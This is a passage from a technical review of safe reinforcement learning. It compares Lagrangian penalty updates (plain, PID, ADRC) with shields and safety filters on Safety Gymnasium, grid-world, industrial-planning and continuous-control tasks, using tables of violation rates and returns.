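| 4 | 2.20 | 18.6 | 1.26 | 22.3 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 20.5 | 0.91 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 38.3 | 1.01 | 25.5 |
| 12 | 1.38 | 37.0 | 1.02 | 25.0 |

With the plain update, cost keeps swinging between about 6 and 41. Stooke and colleagues' PID update includes a proportional term, which depends on the current excess cost. This term damps the swing because it shrinks as soon as cost starts to fall, while the accumulated sum is still growing.

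The improvement from the proportional term shows clearly in only one of the three safety measures. The cost rate hardly changes, with an average cost over the 12 rounds of 27.2 for the plain update and 25.9 with the proportional term. Both versions exceed the limit in seven rounds, but the average excess in those rounds is 12.4 for the plain update and 2.6 with the proportional term.

In real training, the algorithm estimates cost from a limited number of noisy episodes, and the effect of the multiplier changes as the policy changes. PID updates also require setting three gains, and gains that work on one task may fail on another. Ji and colleagues found that their PID agent greatly exceeded the cost limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian during training, but its final policies exceeded the limit on more tasks.

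*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* modifies the update in two ways, using a technique from control engineering called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). First, the multiplier responds to the gap between cost and a moving target, which starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If cost is initially x₀ and not changing, the target at time t is:

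d + (x₀ − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

Here k sets how fast the target tightens. With a limit of 25, an initial cost of 85 and k = 0.1, the target is about 69 at t = 10 and 27 at t = 50. The method allows excess cost early in training to avoid a large overshoot later. Second, an estimator tracks changes in cost that the multiplier doesn't explain, such as noise or a shift in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to offset them. The accompanying theory covers a simplified model of the policy's expected cost and does not guarantee that any individual episode will be safe.

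### Violations during training in 2026

The same study gives recent figures for training on 12 robot and task combinations from Safety Gymnasium. Its "violation rate" is the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit of 25, so an episode with 24 violating steps doesn't count, and one with 26 counts the same as one with 300. The table gives this rate for PPO with each multiplier update, averaged over five seeds, with the average cost per training episode in brackets.

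| Task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% (84.1) | 85.1% (69.0) | 50.2% (34.2) |
| CarCircle | 46.7% (33.5) | 52.8% (31.2) | 21.4% (18.9) |
| CarGoal | 65.2% (40.1) | 62.0% (34.4) | 35.0% (22.0) |
| CarPush | 68.5% (43.4) | 62.4% (33.7) | 42.2% (29.2) |
| RacecarButton | 97.4% (90.5) | 97.4% (103.2) | 81.2% (59.1) |
| RacecarCircle | 58.3% (50.4) | 56.8% (41.0) | 39.9% (35.7) |
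| RacecarGoal | 80.9% (54.2) | 72.3% (49.0) | 47.1% (30.1) |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% (35.5) | 70.8% (49.7) | 47.3% (29.4) |
| AntCircle | 14.0% (17.3) | 10.8% (13.0) | 0.0% (3.2) |

On the three remaining tasks, all with the four-legged Ant robot, the rate was below 1% in every update, presumably because a robot that is still learning to walk reaches few hazards.

With the plain update, average cost over training was above the limit on all eight tasks with wheeled robots. ADRC had the lowest violation rate on every task, but its average cost was still above the limit on six. PID lowered the violation rate on most tasks but raised it on CarCircle and RacecarPush. A final score can also hide high costs earlier in training. On CarButton, PPO-Lagrangian finished at about half the limit in Ji and colleagues' results, while here the average cost per training episode was more than three times the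 limit. Differences between the two implementations may explain part of this gap.

An agent can meet the cost limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes, so a violation rate near 50% does not necessarily mean that the multiplier has failed. On CarCircle, TRPO with the plain update had an average cost of 25.5 and a violation rate of 40%. To reach a much lower violation rate, an agent must keep its average cost well below the limit or make its cost vary less between episodes.

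Staying well below the limit can reduce return. On a task that limits the speed of a hopping robot, TRPO exceeded the limit in 0.9% of training episodes with ADRC and 39.3% with PID, but its average reward was 25% lower with ADRC. On a swimming robot, however, TRPO had a lower violation rate and a higher reward with ADRC than with PID.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* proposes the method that performs best in its own tests, but the method's result on CarButton varied between experiments. The complete ADRC version of PPO had a violation rate of 50.2% in the main results and 93.7% in a separate experiment that removed parts of the method in turn. ADRC still did better than the plain Lagrangian, which reached 99.9% in that second experiment, but the size of its advantage on this task is uncertain.

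Algorithms that reuse past experience have not clearly solved the problem either, although Ray and colleagues considered memory-based methods a promising way to reduce violations during training. Two such algorithms, DDPG and TD3, exceeded the limit in about 99% or more of CarButton episodes with all three multiplier updates. On RacecarButton, with the plain update, DDPG exceeded it in 76% of episodes and TD3 in 72%, compared with 97% for PPO.

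### Tasks outside robotics

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested penalty-trained agents on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, managing inventory and blending chemicals. Many of the decisions are discrete, and one choice can make a constraint impossible to meet several steps later. The researchers used an optimisation solver to find the best reward achievable while satisfying every constraint. The robot suites cannot provide this optimum. The table compares it with TRPO-Lagrangian's average reward over ten test episodes on six of the problems. Negative rewards are operating costs.

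| Problem | Best feasible reward | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power network | −267.7 | −352 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Scheduling power stations | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.19 |
| Grid with batteries | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Scheduling batches in a plant | 363.8 | −12.2 | 71 |

The agent came close to a good solution on some problems and failed on others. On blending, it earned almost no reward and still incurred constraint costs. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the irregular set of feasible actions makes steady improvement difficult. A Lagrangian version of DDPG did much worse on network expansion. Its reward of −19 beat the best feasible reward only because it ignored the constraints, and its constraint cost was 689,140.

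Some of these costs are not violations in the sense used for robots. In the batch-scheduling problem, if the agent starts a task on equipment already in use, the simulator sets the batch size to zero and charges a cost. The agent never carries out the infeasible action, so this cost is closer to a correction penalty. Several other simulators also clip or repair infeasible actions. Units differ between problems, so a cost of 71 on one and a cost of 190 on another cannot be compared as measures of danger.

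### Using these figures as a baseline for shields

None of these benchmark studies included a shielded agent in its main comparison. Their many tasks and seeds show how much violation to expect from penalty training and how widely it varies, but not what a shield would have done on the same tasks. A perfect shield would have had no violations, but its return could have been high or low. In CarButton, for example, the constrained agents may have earned almost nothing because safe behaviour leaves little reward to collect, or because they learned badly under a heavy penalty. A shielded agent that earned a high return with no violations would rule out the first explanation.

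Such a test would need either a model of the robot and the moving obstacles, which the tasks don't supply to the agent, or a filter with a learned component, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments. Ray and colleagues also warn that projection can be sensitive to how a task represents actions, and say they don't know whether Safety Gym's representation is a good one.

A study of shielding can't safely take its penalty baseline from another paper. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid speed task, all with a violation limit of 25. Two each earned about 0.7 times the reward of unconstrained PPO, but one finished at 0.79 times the limit and the other at 2.38 times. The third finished at 0.01 times the limit and earned only 0.05 times PPO's reward. If a shield and its penalty baseline came from different code, differences this large could appear even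 if the shield had no effect.

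## Experiments in grid worlds and other discrete tasks

Small discrete tasks allow the direct comparison that the benchmark suites lack, because researchers can compute which actions are safe in every state of a grid world. In these experiments, the shielded agent usually commits fewer violations during training than the unshielded one. How to interpret this difference depends on the unshielded agent's incentive to avoid violations. Some studies gave it a fixed penalty for violations, one gave it almost no reason to avoid them, and two also trained Lagrangian agents.

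### Fixed penalties

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. They build a shield from a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment, and the shield allows only actions after which the agent can still stay safe whatever the modeled environment does.

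One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds one to two litres per second, and users draw off up to one litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can add six litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by three litres before the agent can reopen it, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches four litres. The algorithm derives both limits before training starts.

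Alshiekh and colleagues made their main comparison between shielding and a penalty in a 9×9 grid, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and lost reward for violations. One additional unshielded agent received a large penalty for unsafe actions. Only the unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward. The large penalty also reduced return, since the agent trained with it never reached the maximum reward that the shielded agent and the other unshielded agent both reached.

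The shielded agent also learned faster, perhaps partly because of how it submitted actions. It gave the shield a ranked list of three, and the shield executed the first safe one. The agent also updated its estimates for the rejected actions, so it could make up to four updates per step. In a second grid, with a moving opponent, only a shielded agent with a three-action list and no correction penalty found the best path. Agents that received a correction penalty, or submitted one action at a time, learned a worse path.

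The shield's effect on return varied across the other three experiments. In a driving task with a penalty for crashes, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and made no difference to the score. Alshiekh and colleagues report reward curves rather than violation counts, so their results don't show how many violations remain when agents are trained with a penalty.

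A shield that guards against every possible move can be too strict when opponents move at random. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead estimated how likely each action was to end badly. In their version of Pac-Man, they learned the ghosts' habits from small mazes, then computed the lowest achievable probability of capture within ten steps of each move. The shield allows a move if:

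δ × (risk of this move) ≤ risk of the safest move

If δ = 0.5 and three moves have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, the shield allows the first two and blocks the third. Because the rule is relative, it would also allow a move with a risk of 0.8 if the safest move had a risk of 0.4.

Both agents gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. They gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught them. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

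| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends when Pac-Man clears the maze or a ghost catches him, so every loss is a violation. In the smallest maze, the agent lost 96% of games without the shield and 16% with it. In the largest maze, both agents lost practically every game, but the shield delayed capture. The shielded agent scored far more, and its average of 340 after the 500-point loss means that it collected at least 84 dots per game. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

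Another experiment tested a partial shield in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift lost 500 points for a collision. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its training runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight had very little further effect.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer repeated this kind of comparison with PPO, using five runs per setting. They added slippery tiles and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds. In the lava task mentioned earlier, an agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into lava, and slippery tiles pushed it north or south with probability 0.1. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high reward early in training and few violations. The unshielded agent could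 keep sliding into lava and still earn a reasonable reward because the penalty was small. For example, an agent that slides into lava in 5% of episodes and reaches the goal in the rest would average 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.

The shield checks each action separately and estimates its risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, so a shielded agent with a threshold of 0.01 can fail in more than 1% of episodes. An agent that took 50 actions in a row, each with an independent 1% chance of a fall, would fall in about 39% of episodes. The shield also allows the least risky actions when none meets the threshold.

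In Pranger and Könighofer's second task, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The agent received a reward of −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. Pranger and Könighofer set the threshold to zero and computed the shield against an opponent that could make any move, although the real one followed a fixed route. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

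These three studies mostly used a single penalty value picked by the designers. Pranger and Könighofer compared two shield thresholds on the lava task but only one penalty, so a different penalty might have led to fewer violations. The only heavier penalty tested was in the 9×9 grid, and it didn't help.

### No penalty at all

All the shields described so far need a model of how the environment changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the model with sensors and a short logic program. The sensors estimate, for example, the probability that there is fire in each neighbouring cell. The program uses rules such as "moving into a cell with fire is a crash" to compute the probability that each action is safe. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's probability of being safe, and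 rescales the results to add up to 1.

The delivery robot's policy gives left, straight and right probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the program puts their chances of being safe at 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the products are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.20, which rescale to about 10%, 52% and 38%. This softer form of masking makes the dangerous action unlikely, but the robot can still take it unless the program gives it a zero chance of being safe.

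Yang and colleagues compared the logic shield with plain PPO and with an older shield that rejects unsafe actions until the policy produces a safe one. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps with five seeds, on two versions of each of three tasks. In Stars the agent collects stars among stationary fires, in Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing a car must stay off the grass. The shields had perfect sensors in these runs. The table gives cumulative violations in training, on a separate scale for each task, with final return in brackets.

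| Task | Plain PPO | Rejection shield | Logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 (0.68) | 0.00 (0.57) | 0.00 (0.71) |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 (0.50) | 0.58 (0.43) | 0.42 (0.44) |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 (0.74) | 0.74 (0.72) | 0.65 (0.85) |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 (0.56) | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 (0.77) | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.21 (0.62) |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 (0.58) | 0.67 (0.55) | 0.17 (0.65) |

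The logic shield had fewer violations than PPO on every task, but PPO was a weak baseline. It had no safety sensors and received no penalty for touching fire or driving on grass. Touching fire did end the episode, so the agent lost the chance to collect any remaining stars. In Car Racing, the agent lost 100 points for leaving the map, but it had no reason to avoid the grass, so its violations there can't be used to judge how well a penalty works.

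Even with perfect sensors, the logic shield left many violations. On the first Pacman task, it reduced them from about 6,400 to about 4,600. The shielded agent also earned a lower return than PPO on the second Stars task and the first Car Racing task.

The rejection shield did worse than no shield in Car Racing. Its sensors detect grass beside the car but don't account for the car's momentum, so the shield can allow an action that carries the car off the track. Yang and colleagues argue that when sensors miss part of the danger, an agent has to act slightly unsafely to learn about the rest. The rejection shield can also reduce return, because the algorithm updates the original policy using actions drawn from the shielded one. This mismatch can lead to a suboptimal policy even when the safety information is perfect. The logic shield avoids the mismatch by using the shielded policy's probabilities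 in the update.

In a fairer test of penalties, Yang and colleagues separated the two parts of their method, which are the shield and an extra loss term equal to −log(probability that the policy acts safely). The loss works like a penalty, since it discourages unsafe policies without blocking any action. But the program can compute it for every available action, so the agent doesn't have to commit a violation first. The next table lists violations for each part alone, again with perfect sensors.

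| Task | Loss only | Shield only |
|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Stars 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The shield and the loss use the same sensors and rules. The shield had fewer violations on the four grid tasks, and in one of them, Pacman, the loss alone barely improved on plain PPO. The loss did better in Car Racing, which Yang and colleagues attribute to momentum that the sensors miss. The loss-only agent also had a higher return on the first Car Racing task, at 1.00 against 0.91. Whether the shield or the loss works better therefore seems to depend on how completely the rules describe the danger.

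### Lagrangian agents and a budget for risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) compared a shield with agents designed to satisfy constraints. The shield keeps small risks from adding up to more than a set limit over an episode. The agent starts with a risk budget p, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Before each move, it gives each possible next state its own budget. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

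Suppose the budget is 0.05 and a move leads to one of two states with equal probability. One is completely safe, and the other is near a bomb, with an unavoidable risk of 0.08. The agent can assign 0.02 to the first and 0.08 to the second, which averages 0.05, so the shield allows the move. If the unavoidable risk were 0.12, the average would be at least 0.06, which is over the budget, so the agent could choose the move only some of the time, mixed with a safer one.

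Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below p, during and after training. If the shield has the exact minimum risks, the best policy under it also gets as much reward as any policy that keeps this probability within p. The designer needs to know the environment's safety-relevant dynamics, but not its rewards.

The experiments compared PPO, PPO with the shield, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on four grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a Pacman game whose safety model has more than 100,000 states. The risk limit ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training on every task and earned close to the maximum reward in all four grid worlds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. The shielded agent's advantage over these two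 was therefore clearest in reward.

Plain PPO, which had no constraint, learned somewhat faster than the shielded agent on most tasks. The difference was largest in the two grid worlds where the agent had to get past lava and each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction. Plain PPO quickly learned to head straight for the goal, while the shielded agent had to find a longer and safer route. This comparison shows how much longer learning takes when the agent must also be safe.

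The training runs were short, at 25,000 to 500,000 steps, compared with the 10 million that Ray and colleagues used for most Safety Gym tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the constrained agents converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict. In the lava tasks, for example, training lasted 200,000 steps, or about 333 episodes of the maximum length, and the limit was 0.01. An agent exactly at that limit would have only three or four violations in 333 episodes, which gives the algorithm very little data for adjusting a multiplier. A longer run might have narrowed the return gap, but would also have given the constrained agents more time to commit violations.

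### Shielding several steps at once

The basic logic shield checks only the next step. When Yang and colleagues extended the look-ahead in Pacman, the violation score fell from 0.82 with one step to 0.65 with two and 0.57 with three. At four steps, though, the program was more than 3,000 times its original size and took 27 seconds to evaluate.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, get a longer view by shielding options. An option is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses as a unit, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. If pₜ is the probability that step t is safe and the option lasts T steps, the option's safety is the expected value of the product:

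p₀ × p₁ × … × p_{T−1}

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the third cell of a street. The first two steps are safe and the third isn't, so the product is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the shield rules out the option before the car enters the street. A one-step shield would let the car drive up to the pedestrian and then block the next move.

The shield can't compute this product in advance without a model of the environment, so a neural network called the safety critic learns to estimate it. After each step of an option, the critic compares its estimate for the current cell with a target. The target is the safety of that step multiplied by the critic's estimate for the next cell, or by 1 if the option ends there. Over many trips, the low value beside the pedestrian spreads back to the start of the street. Ascari and colleagues trained the critic either beforehand or alongside the policy (online).

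The method was tested on two maps in LogiCity, a simplified city simulator. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and a violation ended the episode. Half the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The large map has 43×43 cells and contains a military zone that the agent must never enter. The stochastic map has 23×23 cells and no military zone, but at each step the car has a 30% chance of repeating its previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose.

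The five baselines were all based on PPO. Two chose single steps, one with no shield and the other with the one-step logic shield. The other three chose options. One had no safety mechanism, one had a fixed penalty added to its reward, and one was a Lagrangian agent. Ascari and colleagues tuned the penalties before the main comparison by trying several penalty sizes and multiplier settings. Every agent then trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The table shows how much option shielding reduced cumulative violations relative to the baselines that solved the task.

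| Map | Baseline | Reduction, online critic | Reduction, pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | 87% | To near zero |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian | 83% | To near zero |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrangian | 80% | 99% |
| Stochastic | Options, fixed penalty | 79% | 99% |
| Stochastic | Single steps, one-step shield | 75% | 98% |

All the agents reached nearly optimal return on the stochastic map, so the shielded agents had fewer violations there without sacrificing much return. On the large map, the option agent with no safety mechanism and the Lagrangian agent were the only baselines that consistently reached the goal. The first row shows the reduction in violations relative to having no safety mechanism, and the Lagrangian and fixed-penalty rows show the reduction relative to a tuned penalty. These reductions are similar in this study.

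The comparison with the Lagrangian agent still involves unequal information. Each agent's policy receives only the car's coordinates and whether it is school time. The logic program also receives error-free sensor readings for pedestrians and military cells next to the car, and its rules are correct. The Lagrangian agent must learn about these dangers from the penalties for its violations.

### Safe, but unable to reach the goal

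On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Checking one step ahead is enough for safety there because the car moves exactly as the agent chooses and the dangers stay in place, so the car can always stop or turn away at the last cell. On the stochastic map, the check can come too late, because a car that has just driven up to a pedestrian may repeat that move whatever the agent chooses next. An option shield can avoid this by keeping the car out of the street altogether.

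The one-step shielded agent never reached the goal, most likely because its exploration did not take it far enough. The goal is 30 rows up and 10 columns to the right of the start, and the military zone blocks the direct route all the way to the map's right edge. Going around the zone takes at least 78 moves, and the agent receives no reward until it arrives. Episodes are limited to 800 steps, and a random walk of that length in open space typically ends less than 30 cells from its start. An agent that explores one step at a time may therefore never find the goal, and the shield gives it no information about where the goal is. Plain PPO with single steps also failed on this map, so the shield is unlikely to be the cause. An agent that chooses whole streets needs far fewer decisions to reach the goal. The one-step shielded agent did learn the task on the stochastic map, where the goal is only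 20 cells straight ahead of the start.

Failing to reach the goal can also keep the violation count low. Each episode ends at the first violation, so it can include at most one. An agent that wanders until the 800-step limit completes only 625 episodes in 500,000 steps, while an agent that reaches the goal in 100 steps completes 5,000 and has more chances to hit something. This may be why plain PPO also had few violations on the large map, even without a shield.

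The agent with a fixed penalty also failed on the large map, at every penalty size that Ascari and colleagues tried, even though it chose options and so didn't have the same difficulty covering distance. It may have failed because it incurred the penalty many times before it first reached the goal, and so learned to avoid the risky parts of the map before it had any reason to cross them.

The gap between the online and pretrained critics suggests that option shielding still depends partly on experienced violations. The logic program can identify an unsafe next step before the car takes it, but the critic learns only from steps the car has taken. To learn that a street is dangerous, the critic generally needs an example of the car hitting the pedestrian there, or a similar example from another street. The online critic collects these examples while the policy trains. A pretrained critic needs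 them too, so the near-zero count probably leaves out violations from pretraining.

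## Continuous-control experiments with filters built from a known model

In continuous control, researchers cannot list the safe actions in every state as they can in a grid world. They can still compute a filter before learning starts if they know the system's equations of motion at least roughly. In the four studies, the filtered agents never violated the constraints their filters covered. But some of the agents they were compared with had little or no safety penalty to learn from, so not all of the studies are a good test of filters against penalties.

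### Barrier filters on a pendulum and in a line of cars

An early demonstration came from Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. They added barrier filters to two ordinary learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and compared each filtered agent with its unfiltered version. Their filter uses a version of the barrier condition for discrete time steps:

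h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

Here η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the remaining safety margin the system may use up in one step.

The filter's model of the dynamics could be wrong, so a Gaussian process learned the model's errors during training. This statistical method also measures the uncertainty of its predictions, and the filter adds a margin proportional to that uncertainty. For example, if a car must stay two metres behind the car in front, h is the gap minus two. With a gap of six metres and η = 0.5, h is 4 and may fall to 2, so the next gap must be at least four metres. If the predicted gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the margin is two standard deviations, the filter requires a predicted gap of at least 4.2 metres. The guarantee holds with high probability, and it assumes that the designer has supplied a safe set in which the controls can keep the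 system.

In the first task, a pendulum had to stay within one radian (57°) of upright, and the filter's model overstated its mass and length by 40%. Cheng and colleagues recorded the largest angle in each episode. The filtered agents never left the safe region, while the unfiltered ones went far outside it during training. At first the filter had to hold the pendulum near the edge of the region because the agent's proposed actions were poor, but by the end of training it no longer intervened. The reward gave the unfiltered agents some incentive to stay upright, since it fell with the square of the angle, but it included no separate penalty for crossing the one-radian limit, so an angle of 1.01 radians was penalized barely more than one of 0.99.

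The second task comes closer to testing a fixed penalty. The agent drove the fourth car in a line of five and tried to save fuel in congested traffic. Its reward penalised any gap below three metres. The filter enforced a minimum gap of two metres, and the filtered agents never broke this limit. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training.

A flaw in the penalty may have contributed to these collisions. According to the printed formula, the penalty per step for a gap below three metres is 500 divided by the size of the gap, which gives 200 at 2.5 metres and 500 at one metre. The simulated cars could pass through each other, and the same formula still applied once the gap became negative. A car that had driven 100 metres past the one in front therefore received a penalty of only 5 per step, and it would have had to cross the region with the highest penalty to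 return to its place. The unfiltered DDPG agent's gaps were so far below zero throughout training that they did not fit on the published plot.

The filtered agents also learned faster, although in some runs unfiltered TRPO found an equally good controller. The faster learning was not due to the filter alone, because Cheng and colleagues also changed how the agent learned. A second neural network learned the filter's past corrections and added them to the agent's proposed actions, so that each policy update started from the safe behaviour the system had carried out. DDPG did not find a good policy on the car task with or without the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe throughout, so its safety did not depend on how well it learned.

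### One safe set for replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three types of filter on the same two tasks with the same information about safety. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a target position despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, so it had six state variables and two controls.

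Each task had a single safe set, computed to allow for any disturbance within known bounds. Suppose one boundary of the set is a tilt of 0.30 radians and disturbances can change the next tilt by up to 0.04. The filter accepts an action with a predicted tilt of 0.25, because the worst case is 0.29, and rejects one with a predicted tilt of 0.27. Replacement, projection and masking all used this test, so differences between them came from how each one changed the agent's actions.

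Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. TD3, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, chose continuous actions. Another version of PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, chose from a discrete list. None of the filtered agents violated the safety specification, while the unfiltered agents continued to violate it after their training had converged.

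These unfiltered agents were trained without a safety penalty. The pendulum used the standard reward from the Gym software library, which favours an upright, slow-moving pendulum, and the quadrotor's reward depended on its distance from the target state and, slightly, on its control inputs. The quadrotor's reward gave the agent little reason to avoid the most dangerous states. If we ignore the small control term, the reward is e to the power of minus the distance, so it falls from 1 at the target to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. Moving from 3 to 4 lowers it by only another 0.03. The remaining violations show that a reward for good control did not make these agents safe, but they don't show how many violations a penalty would have prevented.

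The experiment is more informative about the choice of filter. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones earned a higher return than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms, and corrected the agent much less often than projection did. One possible reason is that random replacement gives the agent experience of the whole safe set, while projection keeps returning it to the boundary.

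Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a version of masking for continuous tasks. It shrinks the agent's full range of actions to fit inside a safe range with the same centre. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.2 to 1, the largest safe range centred on zero is −0.2 to 0.2. A proposed action of 0.8 then becomes 0.16, although 0.8 was already safe, and the agent can't use two-thirds of the safe actions. Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a filter to leave safe actions unchanged, which this version doesn't do, so the best achievable return may be lower. Masking's weaker result is therefore at least partly due to this implementation, and a more flexible one might do better.

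Agents using the other two filters, replacement and projection, earned their highest returns and needed the fewest interventions when they were penalized for each unsafe action they proposed. With this penalty, they also earned more than the average unfiltered agent, so safety did not reduce return on this task. Crediting the reward to the executed action instead of the proposed one seemed to help only projection, and it reduced return with replacement.

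### Shields in Safety Gym and around a person

The quadrotor task has no obstacles, and both safety and good performance require staying near one state. In navigation, however, the shortest route to a goal may pass close to a hazard. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) built a shield for Safety Gym's Point robot from simplified equations for its motion. They tested it on the goal and button tasks at two difficulty levels each, with ten seeds and two million training steps.

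Before each small time step, the shield checks whether the robot could carry out the agent's action for that step and then brake to a halt without touching anything. If so, the robot carries out the action. If not, it follows the last braking plan that passed the check. As long as the robot starts at rest in a safe place, it always has a verified way to stop.

The check has to allow for moving obstacles. A robot that travels at one metre per second and can brake at two metres per second squared needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. An obstacle moving at up to 0.5 metres per second could cover another 0.25 metres in that time, so the robot needs at least half a metre of free space between its edge and the obstacle's, plus the distance both could cover during the next step.

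In the goal tasks, the shielded agents had zero cost, which Thumm and colleagues describe as the first guarantee of zero violations in Safety Gym. In the button tasks, their only costs came from pressing wrong buttons, which the shield didn't cover. The shield's guarantee depends on a stopped robot being safe, but a robot that has stopped at a button may not be, because the button can change from correct to incorrect at the moment the robot touches it.

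This partly fills the gap left by the benchmark suites, whose main comparisons included no shielded agents. But the shield received the exact position of every obstacle, while the agent had only simulated distance sensors. Thumm and colleagues consider the comparison with unshielded agents fair because the agent itself never received those positions. The shielded system as a whole still used more information than an unshielded agent. A shield limited to the same sensors would be more restrictive because it would have to allow for obstacles hidden behind others.

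Most of the study concerns interventions, because sudden braking is unpleasant for people and hard on equipment. Thumm and colleagues tried several ways to reduce it. In proactive replacement, the shield checks the agent's whole action in advance and tries random alternatives if the action might lead to emergency braking. In proactive projection, it looks for a safe destination close to the intended one. They also trained a Lagrangian PPO agent, using a PID multiplier to penalize each intervention. This agent ran behind the shield too, so the study tests how well a penalty reduces interventions but not how well it replaces a shield.

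In Safety Gym, proactive projection greatly reduced interventions on all four tasks. It earned slightly less than the ordinary shielded agent but more than the shielded Lagrangian agent. Proactive replacement was less effective because it often failed to find a safe alternative. The Lagrangian agent's one clear advantage was pressing far fewer wrong buttons. A penalty can therefore complement a shield where a rule is hard to enforce in advance and breaking it does little harm.

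A simple correction penalty worked much worse here than in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. On a button task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else and its return collapsed. On the quadrotor, an agent that avoids interventions also stays near its target, but in a crowded navigation task, an agent that avoids them may stay away from the buttons. This could explain why the penalty helped in one study and not in the other.

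Thumm and colleagues also trained a simulated six-joint robot arm to reach targets near a moving person, using five seeds. All the agents had a shield. The ordinary shielded agent caused an emergency intervention on 2.5% of steps, or about 10 per full 400-step episode, down from as much as 7.5% of steps early in training. The two proactive methods, replacement and projection, cut the rate to about 0.25%, or about one intervention per full episode. Replacement did not reduce return, but projection reduced return slightly. The Lagrangian agent failed to combine good performance with few interventions, even after extensive tuning.

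### An override and a penalty with the same warning signal

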